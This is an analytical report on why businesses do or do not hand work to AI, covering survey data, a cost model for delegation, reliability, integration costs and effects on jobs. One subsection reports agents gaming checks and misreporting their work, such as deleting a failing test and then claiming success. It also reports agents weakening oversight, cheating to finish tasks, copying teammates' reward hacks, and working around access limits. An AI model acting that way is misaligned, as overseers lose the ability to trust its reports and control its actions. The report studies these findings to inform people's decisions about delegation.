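In the Census Bureau's 2026 supplement, 56% of American businesses had no plans to use AI within six months. The most common reason they gave was that AI was "not applicable" to their business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. The Independent Tribune, a local newspaper, reports the percentages for North Carolina, where adoption closely matches the national rate. Among businesses there without plans to use AI, about 63% said it was not applicable, roughly 22% cited lack of knowledge, and roughly 22% cited privacy or security. Only 7% cited cost, and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers. Businesses could give more than one reason.

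British firms gave similar answers. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the first round of the British government's survey in 2025, reports that 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and that 51% considered it irrelevant. The most common barrier, at 71%, was that they had not identified a need for AI.

In June 2026, 41% of UK businesses with at least ten employees told the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, reaching 18% among firms with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% of firms cited cost, depending on their size, and fewer cited regulation.

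"Not applicable" is surely accurate for some firms. A roofer with two employees, for example, may have little office work to speed up. But under Bick and colleagues' rule, a manager who gives this answer is judging that the gain is small, and may never have tried to measure it. People who know the least about AI are also the least able to recognise that their lack of knowledge is the obstacle.

The British government's second survey casts doubt on how settled these judgments are. In 2025, at most 20% of businesses used AI or planned to. A year later, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade found that 32% used it. Unless the samples differed greatly or many new firms had entered, at least 12% of businesses would have reported no plans in 2025 and then adopted AI, which is about 15% of the firms without plans.

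American firms have recently been better at predicting their own use. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared expected AI use in the Census survey with actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026. But the total can be accurate even when individual firms are wrong, because some abandon their plans while others adopt AI unexpectedly. The paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match later outcomes in their industries, so firms may be able to predict whether they will use AI without understanding what it will do for them.

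Unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for non-use. The Bank of Canada (2026) surveyed 314 business leaders, 70% of whom personally used AI in a typical week. More than half of the firms either didn't use AI and had no plans to in the next year, or used it only infrequently. At least a fifth of the leaders must therefore use AI personally while running a firm that uses it little or not at all. These leaders evidently know what a chatbot can do, but using AI to write emails is very different from redesigning how a factory schedules its orders.

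Workers give different reasons from firms for not adopting AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites research on 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, where workers who had not adopted ChatGPT most often said they needed training. Employer restrictions were another leading barrier. Because these jobs are highly exposed, few of the workers could plausibly say that AI doesn't apply to their work.

The ranking of barriers also changes with the question and with who answers it. When the polling company YouGov asked small British businesses that use software for their top barriers to AI, 65% chose reliability and accuracy, 51% data security and privacy, and 33% regulation and compliance. These firms may have thought harder about AI than the average business. Firms notice many barriers only when they try to use AI for something important. A shop that has never considered letting AI approve refunds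 won't name liability as an obstacle, but it may run into it as soon as it tries. Low figures for regulation and liability among non-adopters are therefore weak evidence of how much these would slow delegation later.

### How much of the gap is measurement?

No single percentage applies to every comparison, but the data allow some rough limits.

Chance errors in the worker survey account for little of the mismatch between exposure and use across occupations. If *r* is the typical correlation between two waves, the share of variation that a perfect predictor could explain in the average of four waves is about

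4r / (1 + 3r) = (4 × 0.82) / (1 + 3 × 0.82) ≈ 95%

The best exposure score explains 53% of the variation. About 5 of the remaining 47 percentage points come from chance. The other 42 reflect some combination of real barriers, poor estimates of AI's gains, and errors common to all four waves, such as AI use that respondents don't recognise.

Exposure and use are best compared in the same unit, workers who perform a given task. Among the tasks where predicted and actual adoption differ most, the highest predicted rate is 27.8%. Eight tasks share that prediction, so it is probably the typical adoption rate for a fully exposed task. If so, about 72% of workers who perform such tasks don't regularly use generative AI for them. If unrecognised use were as common as reported use, which is a very generous assumption, the true adoption rate would be about 56%, and unrecognised use would account for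 28 of the 72 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Errors in the exposure ratings could move this share in either direction, because some tasks rated as exposed aren't, while AI can now do much more than in 2023.

Measurement can explain more of the gap between exposure and use when the two are in different units. For computer and mathematical occupations, the half weight on augmentation alone could explain just over half of the gap between theoretical and observed exposure. For customer service representatives, the difference in units could explain the entire gap between an exposure score of 70% and an adoption rate of 30%.

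## When is AI reliable enough to be handed a task?

AI is reliable enough to be handed a task when its errors, plus the work of catching them, cost less than having a person do it. A success rate that is high enough for one task can be far too low for another. This may partly explain why workers use AI much more for legal research than for prescribing medical treatments.

### Why assistance needs less reliability

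Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report, at a cost of $50, and AI can produce a usable version for $1 nine times out of ten. A worker who uses AI as an assistant reads each draft closely, which costs $20 of their time, and rewrites the bad ones from scratch. If the worker catches every error, a report costs on average

1 + 20 + 0.1 × 50 = $26

AI would be worth using even if only half its drafts were usable, because the average cost would be $46. The bad drafts would waste some of the worker's time but never reach a client.

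When people delegate a task to AI, they don't read every draft closely, so some errors get through. The average success rate doesn't show how many errors people will catch or how much damage the rest will do.

### A cost rule for delegation

An organisation that wants to minimise its expected cost should delegate a task when

k + c + (1 − p) × [d × w + (1 − d) × L] < w

where *w* is the cost of having a person do the task, *k* is the cost of the AI, *c* is the cost of checking its work, *p* is its success rate, *d* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *L* is the average loss from an error that the check misses. The organisation pays *k* and *c* every time. When the AI fails, the organisation either catches the error and pays a person to redo the work, or misses it and bears the loss.

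Take w = $50, k = $1, c = $10 and d = 0.8. At a success rate of 90%, the decision depends on the loss:

L = $1,000: 1 + 10 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1,000) = $35

L = $5,000: 1 + 10 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5,000) = $115

The organisation should delegate only in the first case, although the AI is equally good in both. The break-even loss is $1,750. With a loss of $5,000, delegation starts to pay at a success rate of about 96%, and at 99% the cost falls to $21.40.

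An average loss is hard to estimate when a few errors cause most of the loss. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures. But if these shares were right, and the four kinds of incident cost $0, $100, $1,000 and $100,000 respectively, the severe incidents would account for about 94% of the total loss. A firm could see dozens of errors in a trial, none of them severe, and greatly underestimate *L*.

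If a firm can pass the losses from AI errors on to its customers, it has less reason to count those losses when deciding whether AI is reliable enough for a task.

### When people make errors too

The rule so far assumes that people always do the task correctly. If they get a share *h* of tasks wrong and nobody checks their work, the condition becomes

k + c + (1 − p) × [d × (w + h × L) + (1 − d) × L] < w + h × L

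With a loss of $5,000 and an AI success rate of 90%, a human error rate of 2% raises the expected cost of human work from $50 to $150, but the expected cost of delegating to AI only from $115 to $123. Delegation is then cheaper, as it would be at any human error rate above about 1.4%.

This comparison favours the AI because only the AI's work is checked. If a colleague also reviews the person's work for $10 and catches 80% of the errors, the cost of using the person falls to about $81, and the organisation should keep the person on the task. A manager who compares checked AI work with unchecked human work may mistake the benefit of checking for a benefit of using AI.

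Human error rates can be high in work that depends on judgment. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical exam for doctors, in which individual examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In another study it cites, 28 people graded programming work with the same rubric, and their agreement was close to zero.

One programming course has delegated grading to AI. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that orally examined 247 students on their own code. No staff were in the room, and nobody reviewed a grade before the system recorded it. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who then read the transcript and the code.

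The AI cost an average of at most $1.37 per sitting. Staff spent two to three hours per exercise reviewing the topics, and a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system over the semester. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the examining alone. Students filed 23 appeals across 461 grades, and 13 of the appeals came from one recurring error, which staff corrected for every affected student.

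The course could delegate this work partly because a wrong grade is reversible and students check their grades without being paid to. But students have little reason to appeal a grade that is too high, so the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the error rate. A fault in shared software, like the recurring error here, affects everyone the software examines, whereas a confused human examiner misgrades only their own students. The software fault can do more damage before anyone notices it, but is easier to correct once someone does.

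### How errors compound

Long tasks give AI more opportunities to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the result, then

probability that n steps all succeed = sⁿ

A small improvement in reliability at each step makes a large difference to the chance that a long task succeeds. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time.

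Checking during the task also helps. If a check after each step catches and fixes 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the 20-step task succeeds 92% of the time. The organisation must then pay for 20 checks instead of one, though reorganising the work could make each check cheaper.

Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. They can do better than it predicts if they notice their own mistakes, because a failed step then no longer ruins the result. But an agent that misunderstands the request at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still deliver something useless.

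### How often AI completes real work

The most direct way to test whether AI can be handed a task is to check whether a client would accept the finished work. According to The Decoder, the Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, worth a combined $144,000. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out less than a year earlier. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do now.

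The cost rule shows how far this is from routine delegation. With a free and perfect check (c = 0 and d = 1), it reduces to

k < p × w

The average project is worth $600, so to save money the AI would have to cost less than 0.158 × 600 = $95 per project. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150. The model may have spent less on average, and a failed attempt can still save a professional some time. A client could also delegate only the kinds of project that AI does well. But delegating every kind of project would be unlikely to save money, even before counting the cost of checks and missed errors.

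Current models still fall short in other professional work. OpenAI said *GPT-6 Astra* could handle "the most demanding professional work" and reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested that model's successor and five others on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Tasks from one small research organisation are not typical of the economy, but its staff know exactly what work they would accept from a colleague.

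AI looks more reliable in usage data. Anthropic's January 2026 index report, based on conversations from November 2025, found that Claude generally succeeded at the tasks people gave it, though less often at those that would take a person longer. Even with success rates taken into account, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

These results are better evidence about assistance than about delegation, because people choose what to bring to Claude and can correct it during the conversation. Claude also judged its own success from the transcripts, and automated judgments like this can be unreliable. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index overstated the success of two new models by a factor of two to three.

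Workers may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to measure time savings instead of asking staff to estimate them.

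### What task length says about reliability

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

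A 50% success rate is too low for most delegation, and requiring a higher rate considerably shortens an AI's horizon, the length of task it can complete at that rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, its 80% horizon would have been longer, at 44 minutes. Even with a constant failure rate, an AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

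*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of METR's time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

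AI is also getting harder to measure as it approaches the limits of the tests. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing capabilities as rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

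Task length may also be a poor guide to whether AI will succeed outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. AI failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't assume that a short task is safe to delegate.

### Right once or right every time

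An organisation that delegates a task usually wants it done correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every family when allowed several tries. But they were consistently right across repeated tries and all four versions for an average of only 85.8% of families, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

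The models could evidently answer these questions but didn't always do so, which means a successful trial run is weak evidence that AI will succeed on a slightly different case. More reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A firm that processes typed forms may therefore have fewer problems than one that processes photographs of damaged cars.

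Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during the design of the test. The test is therefore harder for AI than a random selection of easy questions would be, and these percentages are not error rates for ordinary work.

### When agents cheat or exceed their instructions

The cost rule assumes that errors are accidental and that a check catches a fixed share of them. Some failures are harder to catch because the agent has made incomplete work look finished.

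*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. An AI judge found severe cases of overstated success in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. It found severe cases of agents weakening oversight without permission in 1.9% and 0.0% of sessions, respectively. The two groups may have used different models for different work, so the comparison doesn't show that Transluce's staff supervised their agents better.

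Misleading reports reduce *d*, the share of errors that a check catches. In the example with a loss of $1,000, delegation costs $35 if the reviewer catches 80% of errors but $63.50 if they catch only half. Delegation is justified only in the first case, even though the success rate is 90% in both.

Reliability also depends on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents from 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two Google models released within a week of each other in November had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so rates in everyday work are probably lower.

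An agent can also do its task in ways its user never intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around limits on its access. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it reviewed its safeguards. Unreliability can slow adoption in this way, since even a company that builds agents may withdraw a permission after a few failures that did little harm.

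Adding agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. If agents influence each other like this, a second agent's agreement is weak evidence that the first was right.

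### Work that is cheap to check

How reliable AI must be for a task depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result. The table shows the average cost of delegating a task that a person could do for $50, assuming the AI costs $1 and each missed error costs $5,000. The checking costs and the shares of errors caught are illustrative.

| Type of check | Cost of check | Errors caught | Total at 90% success | Total at 99% | Total at 99.9% |
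|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | $2 | 95% | $33 | $6 | $3 |
| Short human review | $10 | 80% | $115 | $21 | $12 |
| A person redoes the work | $50 | 95% | $81 | $54 | $51 |
| None | $0 | 0% | $501 | $51 | $6 |

Delegating a task to AI is worthwhile even at a success rate of 90% if good automated tests can check the results. Software is the main example, because a programmer can run hundreds of tests in seconds. This is probably one reason why programmers use AI so much. AI also seems to be improving quickly at work that can be checked this way. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

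Tests verify only the behaviour they cover. An easy check becomes misleading when an agent deletes a failing test or writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Firms can keep some tests hidden from the agent, but someone has to write and maintain them.

Many professional tasks have no quick test. To evaluate a floor plan, someone has to open it in the right software, compare it with the measurements and decide whether a client would accept it. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model was crude and untextured. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have missed this. OpenAI has had a similar problem with GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, because the automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the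 experts agree with each other.

When checking a task costs as much as doing it, delegating it saves money only if the organisation does less than a full check, however reliable the AI becomes. In the table, checking less becomes worthwhile just above a success rate of 99%, and at 99.9% skipping the check is cheaper than a short human review. Organisations may therefore start delegating such work quite suddenly, when managers decide that they no longer need to check it.

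### Is this friction temporary?

Reliability may be improving fast enough to remove this friction soon. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. Modest gains are also valuable under the cost rule. When a missed error costs $5,000, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% cuts the cost of delegation from $115 to $21.40. Even if reviewers became careless and caught only half of the errors, the cost at 99% would be about $36, well below the $50 for a person.

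This argument is strong for tasks with limited losses and affordable checks, but weaker where a missed error is very expensive. If AI starts with a 90% success rate, its error rate has to fall by a factor of 2.7 before delegation pays when a missed error costs $5,000, and by a factor of about 51 when it costs $100,000. If error rates halved every six months, the first reduction would take about nine months and the second almost three years. No benchmark has established that pace for errors this rare, and a longer 50% time horizon doesn't show how quickly the last few errors will disappear.

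Organisations also need evidence that a system is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a firm needs about 300 cases in a row without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A department that handles 100 cases a week would finish the first test in three weeks and the second in 30. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, and each replacement can fail in new ways. A firm with few cases may never collect enough evidence of its own, and would then have to rely on the experience of others.

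As AI improves, longer and riskier tasks also become exposed before it is reliable enough for organisations to delegate them. The gap between exposure and delegation could therefore stay wide or grow, even if organisations delegate more work every year.

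## What must an organisation change before it can hand work to AI?

Before an organisation can hand a task to AI, it has to give the AI access to data and software, write down its procedures, set permissions, redesign jobs and train staff. Even perfectly reliable AI can't settle a refund request if it can't look up the order. These integration costs are mostly fixed, so an organisation pays about the same whether AI does the task a hundred or a hundred thousand times a year. Organisations also gain little from speeding up one part of a job while the rest still waits for a person.

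### What integration costs

Consider again the furniture retailer that lets AI settle every refund request under $100. The table lists what it has to pay for.

| Cost | What the retailer has to do | When it has to pay again |
|---|---|---|
| Data and software | Connect the AI to the mailbox, the order records and the payment system | When it replaces one of these systems |
| Written procedures | Write down the refund policy, including exceptions that clerks know only from experience | When the policy changes |
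| Permissions and security | Give the AI an account that can't pay out more than $100, and log what it does | When it gives the AI more authority |
| Roles | Decide who handles the requests that the AI can't settle | When it reorganises the department |
| Training | Teach staff to check the AI's work and take over from it | When it hires people or changes the system |

Few of these costs depend on how many requests arrive. Training costs rise with the number of staff, and a firm with many departments has more roles to redesign, but connecting the AI to the payment system costs the same whether the firm handles ten refunds or ten thousand.

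Suppose the whole project costs $60,000 and lasts three years, or $20,000 a year. After the cost of running and checking the AI, each request saves the retailer $4.

requests needed per year = yearly integration cost / saving per request = 20,000 / 4 = 5,000

A retailer with 50,000 requests a year gains $180,000 annually by handing them to AI, while a shop with 500 loses $18,000, although the AI does the task equally well for both. For the same reason, a firm will automate its frequent refunds long before its rare disputes with suppliers.

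Adoption rises with workplace size. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that 53% of American workers at workplaces with more than 250 employees used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26% at workplaces with fewer than ten. Fixed costs can explain only part of this difference, because a worker can use a chatbot with almost no integration. Large workplaces also have more of the office jobs that suit AI.

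Small firms can avoid some of the cost by buying a finished product from a vendor that has spread its development costs over many customers. Large firms increasingly do this too. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 mostly large, established companies, found that many began by building their own AI tools and later preferred to buy them. One staffing company built a tool for writing job descriptions to gain experience, even though it expected to be able to buy a cheaper one soon. But a bought product doesn't contain the buyer's own exceptions and habits, so the buyer still has to write those down.

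For older AI, development was often the largest obstacle. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the work computer vision could do, measured by wages, was worth automating for American businesses at the costs of the time. A firm usually had to pay for a separate vision system for each task. A single language model can now read refund requests, leases and complaints without separate training for each, so more of the cost is the staff time needed to use it. The programming course that used AI to examine students, for example, paid little for the AI but still needed a teaching assistant to run it.

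Using AI to assist employees takes much less integration than delegating work to it, as a large insurer in the MIT study shows. In April 2023, executives at the company, which Armstrong and Shah call Lambda, ordered a secure chat platform and wanted it ready by 1 May. Thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial. Building AI into particular business processes was much slower. Staff proposed more than 300 uses in 2023, and a committee reviewed them for financial impact, regulation and the company's own AI principles. Lambda chose only about 30 to put into operation. Some of the proposals were probably bad ideas, so friction doesn't explain the whole reduction. But if other firms go through a similar process, that would help explain why most firms that use AI do so in only a few business functions.

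### The slow part of the job

Integration can succeed and still change little if AI covers only part of a job. When a person and an AI work one after the other, the whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

where *f* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over and *s* is how many times faster the AI is. If AI does 60% of a job ten times faster, then

1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

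If AI takes over 60% of a ten-hour job and does that part ten times faster, the job takes 4.6 hours, four of which are the person's part. Even infinitely fast AI would make the whole job only 2.5 times faster than before. Extending the AI's share to 80% without speeding it up helps more, making the job about 3.6 times faster.

Bristol Myers Squibb, a pharmaceutical company in the MIT study, has used generative AI to draft applications for drug approval. Preparing an application after a clinical trial once took up to 12 months. The industry has cut this to about six, and the company hopes to reach three or four. Each week saved matters to patients and to revenue, but faster drafting wouldn't shorten the trial or the regulator's review.

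A firm may also be unable to turn a faster task into lower costs. Armstrong and Shah describe manufacturers that considered using cameras and AI to inspect parts. The workers who inspected parts often had other production tasks, so the factory still needed them. Some could also check a part at a glance, faster than the software. The manufacturers gained image data that could help them trace defects, but they did not necessarily save any working time.

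### How partial automation can make people more valuable

The speed-up formula assumes that a job's output depends only on how long the work takes. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead study jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer used that example in 1993 to illustrate how one bad component can ruin a whole product.

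In the model, a worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it:

output = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(n), with q(i) = a × h(i)

Here *a* is the worker's productivity and h(i) is the time spent on task *i*. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If it automates *k* tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the others, and

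output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, and output is the product of the four tasks' qualities. Each quality starts at 1, so output is also 1. The firm then automates one task at a quality of 0.8. The worker now has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, which raises their quality to 1.33. Output nearly doubles, to 0.8 × 1.33³ ≈ 1.9, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Any machine quality above about 0.42 would have raised output.

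The worker's remaining tasks have also become more valuable. Improving one of them by 10% now adds 0.19 to output, up from 0.10 before automation. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

The example assumes conditions that favour the worker. Few people would do a task a third better because they had a third more time for it. Many employers would assign more cases instead of allowing the extra time, or cut staff if demand didn't grow. Even if output rises, the employer may not share the gain with the worker.

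The tasks that still need a person stop protecting a job once AI can do the last of them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the aleximas blog, gives the hypothetical example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm may save little. If it is the last human task, the firm saves the entire wage. The post therefore rates long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, as more at risk than management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but many different tasks. A job with many tasks could become steadily more valuable as AI takes over most of them, then disappear quickly when AI can do the rest.

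### Who gains when a job changes

Each worker has a bundle of skills and each job is a bundle of tasks, so an employer usually can't fill a single position with one person's skill at calming customers and another's skill at filing records. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, study what happens to wages when AI removes one task from a job and people spend more of their time on the others.

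Suppose a job is half processing records and half dealing with customers. One worker scores 10 at records and 4 with customers, and a colleague scores the reverse. Both average 7, so they earn the same. If AI takes over the records, both workers are equally exposed, but the first worker's relevant skill falls from 7 to 4 while the second's rises from 7 to 10.

Freund and Mann estimated American workers' skills from their wages and choices of occupation, then simulated language models automating information-processing tasks. People who stayed in highly exposed occupations gained on average, while those who left lost, because the leavers tended to specialise in the automated tasks. Newcomers also gained, because AI removed a task that had kept them out. As a result, average wages rose in the more exposed occupations even though the original workers earned less on average. The simulation includes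 no fixed cost of changing occupation, so real leavers could lose more.

The spread of exposure within a job matters as well. An occupation with an exposure of 0.25 in each of its four tasks has the same average as one with an exposure of 1 in a single task and 0 in the rest, but workers in the second can move their effort to the three unaffected tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this effect using records of AI applications that firms' own staff developed between 2010 and 2023. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A similar rise in the concentration of exposure increased the share by about 7.5%.

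To separate the effect of AI from other reasons firms grow or shrink, the researchers used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates. This makes the results better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of firms. But they mostly concern AI that predates ChatGPT and could do far less than current AI. If current AI can do most of a job's tasks, the job's exposure is no longer concentrated in a few of them, and workers have less unaffected work to move to.

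### Why AI takes over work in blocks

The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, the data scientist only has to check the report. If a person does the analysis, someone has to check both the data AI fetched and the report it drafted.

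A firm can therefore save money by giving AI a step that a person does better. Suppose each check costs $10 and a person can do the analysis for $5 less than the AI, including the cost of the AI's errors. Giving the analysis to the AI adds $5 but removes one check, so the firm saves $5 overall, provided the AI is reliable enough to complete the longer chain.

Two jobs with equal exposure can lead to very different amounts of delegation, depending on how their steps are arranged. AI can run through three consecutive exposed steps without interruption, but if unexposed steps separate them, a person has to take over each time. Demirer and colleagues tested this by combining exposure ratings and Claude usage data with the order of steps in documented business processes. They also had a language model put O\*NET tasks in order. AI use appeared in consecutive steps far more often than expected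 by chance, and among similar steps, those next to steps that involved AI were more likely to involve it too. Workflows with scattered exposed steps used AI for a smaller share of their steps.

Classification errors may produce some of this pattern, because neighbouring steps often have similar descriptions and the software that labels Claude conversations can confuse them. The usage data also don't show whether anyone ran the steps as a single chain. Even so, the theory explains how delegation could increase suddenly. Better AI may change little while one weak step still breaks the chain, but once AI can handle that step, several steps may become worth automating at once.

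### Which projects stalled and which succeeded

Many of the companies interviewed for the MIT study between 2023 and 2025 initially counted a project as successful if employees used it. After about a year, in a period Armstrong and Shah call "the revenge of the CFO", finance chiefs wanted evidence of a return.

The projects that grew tended to address a problem the organisation had already tried to solve. Doctors, for example, had long complained about writing up notes after hours, so hospitals had a reason to persist with a tool that drafted notes from recordings of visits. Successful projects also rarely relied on generative AI alone. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions, but older, scripted software sent the replies, because the company couldn't predict what the model would write. Bristol Myers Squibb nearly gave up on its drug-approval tool after early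 failures, then set up a programme in which teams worked on their AI applications in two-week rounds until the applications were ready to use.

Disorganised data caused some of the clearest failures. Several organisations hoped AI would let them skip cleaning up documents and records that had no common format, but Armstrong and Shah found no evidence that this had worked. Without an orderly database to check answers against, staff could not easily tell whether the AI was right.

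The choice of who tests a tool also affects the outcome. A commercial property company first tried its AI tools with its best brokers. They already had the contacts and market knowledge that less experienced brokers lacked, so the two groups needed different things from the software. The company later began designing tools for different types of user.

These accounts come mostly from managers at companies willing to discuss their projects, and the study had no comparison group. Persistence is easy to find in projects that eventually succeeded, but a team that persisted for two years and failed may not have volunteered its story. Demirer and colleagues cite a stronger test, a 2026 experiment on startups by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues gave all the founders the same AI tools and training, and varied only what they taught the founders about reorganising production around AI. Demirer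 and colleagues treat the experiment as evidence that new technology pays off mainly when firms also reorganise.

### Why managers and workers may hold back

Even a manager who wants to cut costs may find that the time AI saves is spread across too many employees to use. If AI saves each of 100 employees 20 minutes a day, it saves about 33 hours a day, the equivalent of four full-time jobs, but it doesn't eliminate anyone's job. To save four salaries, the manager has to redesign the department by moving tasks from some people to others. Some companies in the MIT study instead planned to use programmers' saved time for projects that had been waiting for years.

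Managers also bear more of the risk than of the reward. A department head who automates refunds may end up with a smaller team and budget, and will have to explain any expensive mistake. Managers therefore have good reasons to postpone some projects that may benefit the firm as a whole.

Workers' reactions depend on which tasks the AI takes. Armstrong and Shah report that some organisations provoked resistance by applying AI to work that people enjoyed and valued, while tools that removed drudgery were easier to introduce. Workers can also resist quietly by withholding what they know. The retailer's clerks know which customers get a refund after the deadline, and the AI needs this knowledge in writing. An employer that announces job cuts before collecting it gives the clerks a strong reason to leave out some exceptions. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that some professionals may choose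 not to write down their expertise.

### Why Americans use AI more than Europeans

AI subscriptions cost about the same in the United States and Europe, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much AI use depends on the organisation. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries. Bick and colleagues calculated that differences in workers, occupations, industries and firm sizes account for 55% of the gap. When they also included whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, they could account for nearly all of it.

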